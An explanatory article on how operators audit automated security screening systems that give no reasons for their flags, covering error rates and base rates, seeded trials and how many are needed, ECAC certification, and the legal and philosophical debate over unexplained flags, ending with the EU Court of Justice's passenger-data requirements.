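# How operators audit automated security screening systems that do not explain their flags

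## What screening systems flag and what they tell the operator

Automated security screening uses sensors and software to pick out people, bags or events that may pose a threat. Schools, hospitals, stadiums, shops, stations and airports have adopted it, partly because guards cannot search everyone and get tired when they watch screens for hours. The operator is the organisation that runs the building and uses the system. The supplier is the company that makes, sells or remotely monitors it. When the software detects something suspicious, it raises a flag, and a reviewer, who may be a guard at the door or an employee in a distant monitoring centre, decides whether to act. Many systems give the reviewer little or no explanation for the flag. Auditors then have to work out how well the system performs, and how it treats the people it stops, without that explanation.

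### The main kinds of system

Walk-through weapons scanners resemble metal detectors, but their suppliers promise to distinguish weapons from ordinary belongings so that visitors can keep their bags and phones with them. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), issued in a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case against the maker of one such scanner, Evolv Express, describes how it uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects. The FTC counted Evolv Express scanners in more than 800 schools across 40 states and alleged that they flagged laptops, binders and water bottles.

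Baggage scanners take X-ray images or, in computed tomography (CT), build a three-dimensional image from many X-ray views. Software that recognises explosives by their material has been in use for years, and newer software also recognises guns, knives and other items by shape. CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), a survey by a Swiss security research centre, covered ten suppliers of the newer kind. Their software learns each category of item from hundreds or thousands of example images. Some airports use alarm-only viewing, where reviewers see only the bags that the software has flagged, as one supplier described it in a&s Adria's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*. This makes a miss (a threat that the software does not flag) more serious, because no reviewer looks at that bag.

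Airport body scanners use millimetre waves to find metallic and non-metallic objects under clothing. The TSA, the agency that runs American airport checkpoints, shows its officers the same generic outline for every passenger, with highlights on any area that needs a closer check. The outline doesn't show what caused the alarm. The officer pats down the highlighted area to find out (TSA, 2012).

Other products add software to existing security cameras to detect guns in plain view. The software labels each object in a video frame and sends images of possible guns to a remote centre, where staff check them before police receive an alert, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. The supplier ZeroEyes told the magazine that the screens in its centre stay blank until the software identifies a gun. The reviewers work for the supplier and may never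 have visited the school.

Cameras can also monitor behaviour, such as loitering, fighting or slipping through a ticket gate behind someone else. In an earlier trial on the London Underground, software meant to catch fare evaders flagged children walking closely behind their parents, according to City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests*. Behaviour flags are harder to check than the others because a guard can search a bag for a knife, but a flag for suspicious movement often leaves nothing to find.

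Face matching compares passers-by with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people whom the police or a shop want to find. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the system captures a face, converts its features into a numerical template, and scores how similar that template is to each one on the list. A face-matching flag means only that two faces resemble each other, and it doesn't show what the person is doing or carrying. A false alarm means that the person flagged is not the person on the watchlist.

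### From sensor reading to flag

Screening systems use very different sensors but process the readings in much the same way. The reading might be a disturbance in a magnetic field, an X-ray image or a frame of video. Software reduces it to a set of measurements, and a model scores how closely those resemble what the system is meant to find. If the score reaches a threshold, the system raises a flag. Increasing the sensitivity setting lowers this threshold, so weaker resemblances also produce flags.

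Face matching offers the clearest public figures on what the setting does. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the software on video of 401 recruits, who walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about 4,000 times in total. The first run included the recruits' photographs on the watchlist and measured how often the software recognised them. The second used only about 180,000 photographs of other people and measured how often the software mistook a recruit for someone else.

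| Face-match threshold | Recruits correctly recognised | Passes with a false match | Number of false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 48 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 21 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 7 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 2 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | 0 |

Every row in the table comes from the same software run on the same video. Raising the threshold from 45 to 63 removed all 48 false matches but lowered the recognition rate by about eleven percentage points. Zero false matches in 4,000 passes does not prove that the false match rate is zero. The researchers expect a watchlist one tenth as long to produce about one tenth as many false matches, so at threshold 55 the rate would fall from 0.17% to 0.017%, or 1 in 5,700. A performance figure therefore means little without the threshold setting and the conditions of use.

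An auditor also cannot compare threshold values across products, because each value has meaning only within its own system. The thresholds in this test use a scale on which 55 is a plausible working value, while POST reports that some British police systems use 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The operator's own staff can often change the sensitivity setting. Evolv (2025) advertises selectable sensitivity, and CEIA, which makes a rival walk-through scanner, promotes a phone app that lets security personnel adjust sensitivity without technical expertise. A system may therefore perform differently in use than it did when tested. In its case against Evolv, the FTC alleged that a school raised its setting after a miss and then faced a 50% false alarm rate. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), which guides British forces on face matching, warns against seeking the highest possible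 recognition rate, because false alerts may become too numerous to manage. Some products keep the evidence an auditor would need. For example, the network software that CEIA sells for its detectors logs every change to them.

### What the reviewer sees

A stated reason is whatever the system or supplier gives to explain a flag. The simplest is a light. CEIA's walk-through scanner has one indication for a person who passes without an alarm, another for a person who sets one off, and a separate one for shoes. A guard who sees the general alarm knows only that something triggered it, and has to search to find out what.

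A box on an image shows the operator where to search. Evolv's tablet displays a photograph of the person with a red box around the location of the possible threat, and baggage software usually draws a coloured box around the suspect item. According to Passenger Terminal Today, body scanners show yellow boxes on a generic body outline for an alarm and a green screen for a clear result. The boxes spare people a full search, but the reviewer still does not know which feature of the object raised the score above the alarm threshold.

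Some systems add a category label such as "knife" or "gun". CASRA found that most baggage software records the category in a report that staff can consult later but does not display it by default during screening. Most suppliers also leave the confidence score off the screen, although it is usually available. One argument for showing less is that, according to CASRA, the software puts items in the wrong category more often when the displayed categories are finer. Because the stored record may contain more than the reviewer saw during screening, auditors need to examine the record and the display separately.

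Evolv tells customers that the weapon type in its scanners' alert records comes from the person at the tablet, who tags the image after confirming an item. That label is part of the disposition, the recorded outcome of a flag after review or search, but someone reading it months later could easily mistake it for the system's output.

The most detailed reason a system can give is a written sentence, for example that a man near the east door appears to be holding a rifle. Such a sentence is easy to act on and to dispute, since anyone can check the image for a man, a door and a rifle. It is harder to tell whether the reason is faithful, meaning that it names what actually caused the flag. The same doubt applies to heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the flag most.

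### Why the reason is missing

Sometimes not even the supplier knows why a system flagged an item. Most recent detection software relies on deep learning, in which training adjusts an enormous number of internal values in a many-layered network until its outputs fit the training images. Engineers can inspect every value and still be unable to explain why one umbrella scored higher than another.

In other cases the supplier knows more than it will disclose. When CASRA asked suppliers for their detection and false alarm rates, some gave none. IPVM, a trade publication on surveillance products, reports in its *Smart Metal / "Weapon" Detectors Tutorial* that Evolv listed 23 competitors as part of a tactic to block access to information. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) reports that suppliers' claims about their baggage software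 have so far been difficult to verify independently.

Governments also withhold information for security reasons, since a full account of what a scanner can detect would help people who mean harm. When GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, published its review of airport body scanners, it left out material that the TSA and its parent department deemed classified or sensitive, including evidence the auditors had seen and recommendations for improving the scanners.

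A guard at a door sees a light come on without explanation, whatever the reason for the silence, but that reason makes a large difference to an audit. If the explanation is a trade secret, a contract can oblige the supplier to open its test records to an examiner under a confidentiality agreement. If it is officially secret, an examiner with the right clearance can review it. If nobody can interpret the model, neither arrangement helps, and the operator has to rely on tests of what the system does or buy a different system. These causes also overlap, and outsiders cannot always separate them. For example, only project members and regulators may read the fuller version of CASRA's survey, a restriction that could protect suppliers, airports or both. An operator should therefore ask early who, if anyone, knows why the system raises its flags.

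### Counting the errors

People who use different measures to judge these systems often misunderstand each other. To illustrate the measures, suppose 10,000 people visit a stadium and 5 of them carry a weapon. The base rate, the share of everything screened that is a real threat, is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. Suppose also that the scanner flags 90% of the people who are armed (its detection rate) and 5% of the people who are not (its false alarm rate).

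| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 9,495 | 9,995 |

The half-persons are averages over many such days. On a typical day the scanner raises about 504 flags, of which 4.5 are correct. Precision, the share of flags that turn out to be real threats, is 4.5 divided by 504, or roughly 0.9%. In general:

precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

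This scanner's 500 false alarms amount to 5% of the harmless people who came in and 99% of all its flags. The supplier can truthfully quote the first figure, and a critic can truthfully quote the second. A harmless visitor can use the first to judge how likely a search is, but a guard deciding how to approach a flagged person needs the second.

The scanner is still useful despite its low precision, because a flag raises the chance that a visitor is armed from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 112. Reducing false alarms would improve precision much more than raising the detection rate would. With a false alarm rate of 0.5%, precision rises to about 8%, while a scanner that caught all five armed visitors would still have a precision of only 1%. Overall accuracy is the least trustworthy claim, because this scanner is right about 95% of visitors and a broken one that never flagged anybody would be right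 about 99.95%.

In practice, too, a system can have a low false alarm rate while most of its alerts are false. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, police cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one genuine one. The campaign group Big Brother Watch uses this case to show that the error rate can be given as 0.081%, the share of scanned faces that triggered false alerts, or as 87.5%, the share of alerts that were false. Some systems produce mostly correct alerts. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's system in 2024–25 were true. But where wanted people seldom pass the cameras, even a very low false alarm rate doesn't ensure that most alerts are correct. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that more than 500,000 scans in a 2026 trial at London railway stations produced one alert, which was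 false.

These measures also need different evidence. Operators can calculate precision from dispositions, provided that staff record them honestly, but the false alarm rate also requires a count of everyone who passed through. The detection rate is the hardest to measure because a miss normally leaves no record. The College of Policing states that forces can measure the detection rate for face matching only by sending known people past the cameras. This is a seeded test, in which staff put a known item, person or staged event through the system and record whether the system flags it.

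People who agree on this arithmetic still disagree about when an operator may use a system that does not explain its flags. Some think a scanner need not give reasons if its detection and false alarm rates are good and have been independently measured. Others insist that each flag come with a reason that the reviewer, the person stopped or a later auditor can check. A third group accepts unexplained flags as long as a competent person reviews each one before anyone acts on it. The strictest view is that operators should refuse any screening that nobody can validate, above all software said to detect threats from people's behaviour.

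## The view that tested performance is enough

People who would accept unexplained flags from a well-tested scanner point out that police already search cars and luggage when a sniffer dog reacts, even though the dog cannot explain what it smelled.

### The drug dog in *Florida v. Harris*

In 2006 William Wheetley, a sheriff's officer in Liberty County, Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck because of an expired licence plate. Harris looked nervous and refused a search, so Wheetley walked his dog, Aldo, around the truck. Aldo signalled at the driver's door handle. Wheetley found none of the five drugs Aldo had learned to detect, but he found ingredients for methamphetamine and arrested Harris. At a later stop Aldo signalled at the same truck again, but Wheetley found nothing of interest.

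Florida's supreme court ruled that Aldo's signal had not justified the search. It wanted to see the dog's record in the field, including how often he had signalled when there were no drugs. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Justice Elena Kagan argued in the Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, that field records undercount misses and can overcount false alarms. If a dog ignores a car that contains drugs, the officer has no reason to search it, so nobody learns of the miss. If a dog signals and the officer finds nothing, the dog may still have been right, because the smell of a drug can linger after the drug has gone. In a controlled test, the organisers know where the drugs are and can count both kinds of error. The Court therefore held that good results in certification or recent training can be enough to justify trusting a dog's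 signal.

The Court also allowed a defendant to argue that the tests were too lax, or that something went wrong on the day, for example because the handler unintentionally cued the dog. Harris's lawyers asked the Supreme Court whether Aldo's training had included enough blind tests, in which the handler doesn't know where the drugs are, but the Court did not consider the question because they had not raised it at trial.

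The Court's point about misses applies to security scanners. Guards don't normally search visitors whom the scanner has cleared, and only random searches of these visitors would reveal some misses. Its point about false alarms applies less well. A dog can correctly smell a drug that is no longer there, but when a weapons scanner flags a laptop, the guard can open the bag and see that the flag was wrong. Field records of false alarms therefore deserve more weight for scanners than the Court gave them for dogs.

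The case is a weaker precedent for mass screening in other ways too. Wheetley used Aldo on a driver he already suspected, whereas a scanner at a school checks everyone, so a much smaller share of its flags will be right. The Court was also deciding only whether the police had probable cause, which requires a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. The evidence about Aldo was thin by engineering standards, because his training logs showed that he always found the hidden drugs, but the opinion gives no figure for how often he signalled at empty cars. EPIC, a US privacy group, filed a brief in the case that argued that research and national standards are needed to establish that future detection techniques are reliable.

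### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made a more general case in 2019, writing about medical software. People often expect experts to explain their recommendations, as a structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand. London argues that engineers can do this because they understand most of the causes involved, and that doctors often don't. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and nobody is yet certain why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. London concludes that choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it may harm patients.

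His argument comes with conditions. Regulators should restrict each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. Developers should test it on varied data, find out where it fails, and run trials comparing it with existing practice. Hospitals should then keep auditing it. By the same standard, a scanner that has passed tests for detecting guns at a stadium would still need testing before anyone trusted it to detect knives at a school.

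Both sides of the medical debate cite a program that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low risk. These patients did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Critics take this as proof that people need to see how such programs work. London replies that the prediction was accurate for patients who receive the usual care, and that the error would be using it to decide who needs care. He is right about the error, but someone still had to notice the pattern, and a good overall accuracy score would not have revealed it.

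Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that it is reasonable to believe the output of software whose workings nobody can follow if the process behind it produces trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. Evidence that a process is reliable can come from checks against known answers and experimental data, tests of whether results hold up when the model's assumptions change, the history of similar systems, and expert judgement. They also doubt that explanations can replace this evidence, because an explanation such as a heat map comes from a second piece of software, which the user also needs some reason to trust.

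The phrase "most of the time" can mislead when real threats are rare. In the earlier stadium example, only about 1 flag in 112 was correct, so a guard who believed that each flagged visitor was armed would nearly always be wrong. The test results support the weaker belief that a flagged visitor is much more likely to be armed than an average one, which justifies looking in the visitor's bag but not drawing a gun.

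Durán and Jongsma accept that a trustworthy result does not settle what to do. Their example is software that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Two doctors may both trust the prediction, but one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of the argument compelling but still see reasons for fear. Blackman, in a 2025 review of the medical debate, finds a strong case against letting unexplained software act on its own, but not an equally strong one against all medical software that lacks explanations.

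### Designing a test

The view depends on good measurements, and suppliers' own figures rarely provide them. The baggage software suppliers that answered CASRA's questions reported detection rates above 80%, and often above 90%, for almost every category of item. Their false alarm rates ranged from almost zero to 10%. Each supplier used its own set of items, so a buyer cannot use these figures to compare products. An operator needs a seeded test run by someone with no stake in the result.

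The organisers begin by listing the threats the system should catch and the harmless things people bring into the building, such as laptops, binders, water bottles, umbrellas and medical devices, and this choice can decide the outcome. *Towards Automatic Threat Detection* (Akcay and Breckon, 2020) collects published results for software that finds objects in X-ray images. The best score was 0.974 out of 1 on one set of baggage images and 0.439 on another, which contained more than a million images from subway stations. Some of the gap arose because the programs and the categories of object differed, but a buyer can't learn much from either score without knowing what was in the images.

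Next, the organisers fix the sensitivity setting and record the software version. They also decide how many trials to run and what result would count as a pass. If they don't fix the setting, someone can measure detection at a high setting and false alarms at a low one, then advertise two figures that the scanner never achieves together.

A computer then randomly decides who carries each item, through which entrance and at what time. Without this step, one staff member might carry the test gun every time, and the results would partly reflect that person's build, clothing and walking speed. Some carriers should have only harmless belongings. The organisers use inert test items and tell a supervisor and the local police about the exercise, so that nobody mistakes it for an attack.

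The guards reviewing the flags should not know who is carrying which test items, for the same reason that a drug dog's handler should not know where the drugs are. A guard who expects a test item may look harder at the screen or send the carrier back for a second pass. An operator can measure the software alone by logging its flags automatically and leaving the guards' decisions out of the calculation, but it needs both the flags and the decisions to measure the whole checkpoint.

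Staff then record every pass, whether or not it produces a flag, noting the item, the carrier, the setting, the software version, the result and any stated reason. The stated reason matters even to people who don't insist on explanations. Suppose a carrier is wearing a large belt buckle and has a test knife in a bag, and the scanner draws its box around the buckle. A simple count of flags would include this as a detection, although the scanner may have missed the knife. Sending the same person through without the knife helps show which object caused the flag.

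The last step is to repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the software or the operator changes the setting. This is expensive, and suppliers update often. According to a&s Adria, Smiths Detection's baggage software receives continual updates based on new data from regulators and airports. An operator can run a smaller test after a minor update, but until someone has checked the new version, the measured error rates apply only to the old one.

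### How many trials are enough

Suppose that a scanner's true miss rate is p and that the operator runs n independent trials with test items. The chance that the scanner catches every item is (1 − p)^n. If p were 5%, the chance of 59 catches in a row would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. A scanner that misses 5% of threats or more would therefore need unusual luck to produce a clean run of 59. The largest miss rate that remains plausible comes from setting that chance to 5% and solving for p:

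(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound. After 59 trials without a miss, the operator can claim a miss rate under 5%, and after 299, a rate under 1%. If the scanner catches all 20 items in a sales demonstration, the operator can claim only that the miss rate is under 14%.

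When the scanner does miss something, the bound is the value of p at which the chance of that many misses or fewer is 5%. Take 100 trials with two misses. The observed miss rate is 2%, and the bound comes from adding up the chances of no misses, one miss and two misses:

(1 − p)^100 + 100p(1 − p)^99 + 4,950p²(1 − p)^98 = 0.05

The solution is about 6.2%, so this test does not support a claim of "under 5%", even though the scanner caught 98 of 100 items. The table shows how many trials each claim requires.

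| Misses | Trials needed for "under 5%" | Trials needed for "under 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The operator must choose the number of trials in advance. If it plans 59, sees a miss and then keeps adding trials until the results look acceptable, it gives a poor scanner several chances to pass by luck, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The trials must also be independent, and repeated passes with the same item and carrier are not. If a scanner detects a knife in one person's bag, it will probably detect it again a minute later, because almost nothing has changed. Three hundred such passes show that the scanner responds consistently to that knife on that person, but they show very little about how it responds to other knives and other people.

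A standard approximation adjusts for repeated passes by the same carrier. If each carrier makes m passes, and r measures how alike one carrier's results are on a scale from 0 to 1, then n total passes are equivalent to about n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. Suppose that ten carriers make 30 passes each without a miss and that r is 0.2. The 300 passes are then equivalent to about 44 independent ones, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 1% to nearly 7%. The operator cannot estimate r from a test without misses, so it is safer to use many carriers and many examples of each item, with few repeats.

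The same reasoning applies to false alarms. In the National Physical Laboratory's face-matching test, the highest threshold produced no false matches in about 4,000 passes. If those passes were independent, the upper bound on the false match rate would be about 0.075%. But only 401 people took part, and someone who resembles a person on the watchlist will do so on every pass. If repeat passes added no information, the bound would be about 0.75%.

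Pooling different threats causes a related problem. An operator might run 300 trials without a miss, spread evenly over ten kinds of item, and report a miss rate under 1%. That figure is an average for this particular mixture. The 30 trials for each kind support only a claim of under 10% for that kind. To claim under 5% for every kind separately, the operator would need at least 590 trials in total.

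### A school district's own trial

Few operators publish their own tests, but the school district in Escondido, California (EUSD), did. EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection* (2022) describes a trial on 31 August 2022 in which officers carried guns past the district's security cameras to see whether Omnilert's software would detect them. One car-park camera produced no detections and another produced two. At the district office, the entrance camera produced three and the lobby camera seven. The tester had expected more detections from nearly every camera, given how long the officers had been in view with their weapons showing.

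The trial had strengths. The district used its own buildings and cameras, kept video so that staff could investigate the failures, and published disappointing results. It also discovered that one lobby camera was badly placed. But the write-up does not give the number of passes the officers made, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from it. Seven detections could mean seven out of eight or seven out of seventy. It also reports no trials with harmless objects, so the false alarm rate is unknown. The test is four years old, which makes it weak evidence about the software Omnilert sells today. The district could have obtained usable rates from the same morning's work by counting the passes and adding a few dozen with harmless objects.

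### Tests at working checkpoints

Airports also test screening while passengers are passing through. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. The system then reveals that the threat was false and records whether the reviewer reported it. Akcay and Breckon explain that the software combines an outline of the threat with the harmless image so that the object appears to be in the bag.

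Regulators have an interest in the images because reviewers who see the same ones repeatedly may learn to recognise the images instead of the threats. An early European Commission act on the subject called for a review of the requirements at least every two years, with particular attention to the number of images available. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2016, updated 2025) lists the approved library of fictional threats for airport equipment.

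This method can produce thousands of trials at little cost, but it mainly tests the person. The false threat never passes through the scanner, so a correct answer does not show that the scanner would have produced a clear image of a real one. The method helps even less where reviewers see only the bags that the software has flagged. Adding an image to one of those bags tests whether the reviewer agrees with a flag, but it can't show which threats the software would have failed to flag.

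CASRA found that some suppliers also train their software on composite images of this kind. An auditor who tests that software with similar composites may overestimate its performance, since it could have learned to detect traces of the editing. Physical test items in real bags avoid this problem.

Covert tests do use physical items. An inspector poses as a passenger and takes a test item through a live checkpoint without the staff knowing. This checks the scanner, the reviewer and the search together, under ordinary working conditions. Operators run few of these tests because each one takes an inspector's time and may disrupt the checkpoint. Ten covert tests without a miss show only that the checkpoint misses fewer than 26% of such items, so covert tests are better at exposing serious weaknesses than at measuring a low miss rate. After a failure, inspectors must check the scanner's log to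 find out whether the scanner or the guard was at fault.

### Official certification

Most operators cannot run hundreds of trials, so they rely on official testing where it exists. Such testing is most developed in European aviation. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body, coordinates a programme in which laboratories test equipment against common performance standards. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* explains that national authorities use the results to decide what airports may install. Since 2020 the European Commission has required this testing before it approves equipment for the EU.

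The European Commission (2023) amended its aviation security rules to cover software that recognises prohibited items, among other equipment. By 28 July 2026, ECAC (2026) listed products from two suppliers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection, as meeting Standard 1. Each entry applies only to a stated combination of scanner model, software version and baggage tray. This restriction makes sense because *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) names the variety of scanners among the main obstacles to accurate detection. An airport that uses the same software on another scanner model is using a combination that the laboratory did not test.

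Updates make test results harder to rely on. Smiths Detection's entry covers two software versions and notes a change that ECAC's management group accepted as having no effect on detection. Such decisions do not always require a new laboratory test. ECAC's *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)*, a letter about a change to one of the company's scanners, shows that a German laboratory reviewed evidence supplied by the manufacturer. Testing every change in full might be impractical. The laboratories were so far behind with another type of equipment, explosive trace detectors, that the European Commission postponed an October 2025 deadline for new software by at least a year. Still, an auditor should ask which versions a laboratory has tested and which it has approved by reviewing documents.

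Suppliers claim more for these results than ECAC does. SeeTrue (2026) announced that it had received "formal ECAC certification and approval", but ECAC states that its evaluation is neither, and that national authorities are responsible for both. Some countries set additional requirements. According to ASDNews' *Smiths Detection Becomes 1st and Only Supplier* (2024), the Dutch authorities tested Smiths Detection's software against their own detection requirements as well as Standard 1. Buyers also need to check the exact product, because the company sells an entry-level version without a certified algorithm.

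The greatest problem for the tested-performance view is that the public list contains no error rates. It shows that a product met the standard, but not how many threats it missed or how many harmless bags it flagged. This matters most for alarm-only screening, which Smiths Detection (2026) says its result makes possible, because passengers' safety then depends directly on a detection rate they cannot see. Secrecy may be justified here, but it means the public has to trust the regulator's judgement because it cannot check the figures.

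In the United States, the TSA assesses checkpoint equipment against its own standards, according to the trade site AviationSouk. The agency joined the European programme as an associated authority in June 2025, which may bring the two systems closer. ASTM F792, an American-led standard used worldwide, has a narrower scope. According to NIST, the US government's measurement institute, the standard is used to assess a scanner's image quality and its ability to distinguish materials. A scanner could do well on both and still run software that fails to recognise a gun.

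The EU Global Threats programme's study of February 2026 found that performance measures and testing standards for this software still need to be clarified. It also found that a shortage of good images of rarely seen items, such as firearm parts, holds back development. The study recommends that regulators keep revising their tests with advice from experts on firearms trafficking, because the weapons are changing. It also proposes a shared European library of X-ray images for training and testing. This would make suppliers' figures comparable for the first time, provided that the test images were kept separate so that suppliers could not train their software on them.

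The ECAC programme also tests body scanners and walk-through metal detectors, but against standards written for airports. Its lists do not show how often a walk-through scanner flags pupils' laptops and binders, so a school that wants to know has to find an independent test, such as the stadium test of Evolv's scanner, or run its own.

### What a rate says about one person

Critics object that an error rate only measures how a scanner performs across many people. Someone stopped by a guard after a flag wants to know what the scanner detected on them, and learning that it has a 5% false alarm rate does not answer that question.

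Supporters reply that all evidence about individuals depends on how reliable such evidence has been in other cases. Even an apparently specific reason, such as "object shaped like a knife", is useful only if objects given that label often turn out to be knives. They add that staff can treat a flag as a reason for a short, polite bag check rather than as an accusation. A false alarm then does little harm, and the check establishes what the person is carrying. *Florida v. Harris* also shows that a court can trust a detector's general record and still give people the right to dispute what happened in a particular case.

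The reply is convincing for brief checks, but it has to account for differences between people that averages hide. Suppose that 2% of a stadium's visitors use wheelchairs and that the scanner wrongly flags half of them, along with about 4% of everyone else. The overall false alarm rate is still 5%. If wheelchair users are as likely as other visitors to be armed, a flagged wheelchair user has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being armed, compared with about 1 in 92 for other flagged visitors. The overall figure of 1 in 112 is wrong for both groups, and the guards spend much of their time searching wheelchair users for almost no benefit.

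Supporters can answer this by demanding more testing, with separate rates for wheelchair users, people with medical implants and any other group likely to have trouble with the scanner. They are right to ask for this, but each group needs its own trials, and 59 clean passes support only a claim of "under 5%" for that group. No operator can test every combination of body, clothing and belongings.

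False alarms also tend to fall on the same people repeatedly. At a school with a 5% false alarm rate, most pupils may never have one, rather than each having one on one morning in twenty. A pupil whose binder sets off the scanner on Monday will probably set it off on Tuesday too. With better statistics, the school could estimate how many such pupils to expect, but the pupil still wouldn't know to leave the binder at home.

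## The view that a flag must come with a reason that can be checked

If the school could tell the pupil that her binder sets off the scanner, she could use a different binder. Some critics of unexplained screening think people are owed this kind of information even if the system's error rate is low. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues for this view in discussing how developers should build software for serious decisions, and Kiel Brennan-Marquez, a legal scholar, in discussing what entitles the police to suspect someone.

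### Readable models and testable suspicion

When people complain that software doesn't explain its results, developers often add a second program to explain them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this is likely to perpetuate bad practice. An explanation that matched the original model in every case would be a copy of it, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Rudin wants developers to build models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score. The stated reason is then faithful to the model because it is the model's own calculation.

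*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial Rudin co-wrote, questions whether serious decisions ever require an unreadable or secret model, and criticizes most developers for never trying to build a readable one.

American police need probable cause for many searches. Brennan-Marquez (2017) argues in *Plausible Cause* that this rule requires the police to be able to explain why the facts they observed suggest wrongdoing, and that a judge must be able to scrutinise the explanation. On this view, statistics are not a substitute, because a judge who sees only a success rate cannot ask whether the facts have an innocent explanation, or whether the suspicion rests on something the law forbids, such as religion. Brennan-Marquez thinks more accurate software would not solve this problem, because judging depends more on prudence than on intelligence.

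American courts have often agreed with this view. Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, imagines a model, known to be 80% accurate, that predicts a particular car is carrying drugs. Courts have consistently found that statistical evidence of this kind reveals too little about the individual. *Florida v. Harris* is hard to reconcile with that pattern, since the Supreme Court accepted a dog's unexplained signal based on the dog's training.

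A 2017 reply, *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, accepts that probable cause requires explanation as well as probability. It disputes the claim that machines cannot provide the explanation because they ultimately produce numbers, and argues that Brennan-Marquez's hypothetical device hides flaws in his reasoning. In practice, a guard might report both that the scanner marked a visitor's left pocket and that a handle was sticking out of it.

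The argument from probable cause is also limited, because airports search everyone and courts generally allow this without suspicion of any individual. Brennan-Marquez's requirement therefore applies most directly to police stops and arrests prompted by a flag, and only by analogy to routine bag checks.

### What a reason is for

A reason can help the flagged person contest the flag, help the reviewer decide faster, or help an auditor find a system that raises correct flags for the wrong reasons. These purposes call for different kinds of reason.

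Suppose a shop's face-matching software mistakes a customer for someone the shop has banned. To contest the flag, she needs to be told in plain words, before the shop throws her out, that the software matched her face with a photograph. Ideally, she would also see the photograph. The need for a reason is weaker where a search can settle whether a flag is correct, so the demand for reasons is strongest for face matches and behaviour flags.

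A reason can help a reviewer without accurately showing what triggered the flag. A box that usually marks the right object saves searching time, even if the software reacted to something beside it. The operator can measure this benefit by giving reviewers the same images with and without boxes and comparing their speed and errors. If reviewers work faster with the boxes but make more mistakes, the boxes may not be worth having.

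An auditor needs a faithful reason, though not immediately. Suppose a supplier photographed all its training guns in grey trays. The software might learn to flag grey trays, pass every test that used them, and then fail in a building with blue ones. A faithful reason would show that the software was responding to the tray, whereas a box drawn around the gun would hide this. The pneumonia program described earlier had a similar fault. Researchers discovered it because a simpler model trained on the same records explicitly treated asthma as lowering the risk of death.

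An operator can give the auditor details that it withholds from visitors, because the auditor can receive them weeks later and in confidence. European judges have similarly distinguished what the person affected may know from what a court may examine.

### The passenger-data judgment

EU law requires airlines to send booking data on passengers entering or leaving the EU to a national unit, which looks for possible terrorists and serious criminals. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and with criteria set in advance. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the scheme, and the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on it in June 2022.

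This system screens records rather than bags, but it too has low precision. According to European Commission figures that the Court cited, human review found that at least five out of six people the software identified in 2018 and 2019 were incorrect matches. The Court upheld the scheme by interpreting the directive narrowly enough to make it compatible with fundamental rights, and it set limits on the software.

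The CJEU held that the directive's requirement of "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight they give them, without human intervention or review. The court also objected that if nobody can understand why a program produced a match, the staff who must review each match may have no explanation to check. The person flagged may also lose the right to an effective remedy in court, particularly if they are trying to show discrimination.

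For systems that remain lawful, the Court's requirements amount to a fairly complete audit plan:

- The criteria must take account of facts that point away from suspicion as well as towards it, and the unit must review them regularly to reduce false alarms.
- Staff must review every match individually, using objective criteria that help them spot both false alarms and discrimination.
- The unit must keep documentation of the automated processing and of the human review.
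- When the two disagree, the authorities must give preference to the human review.

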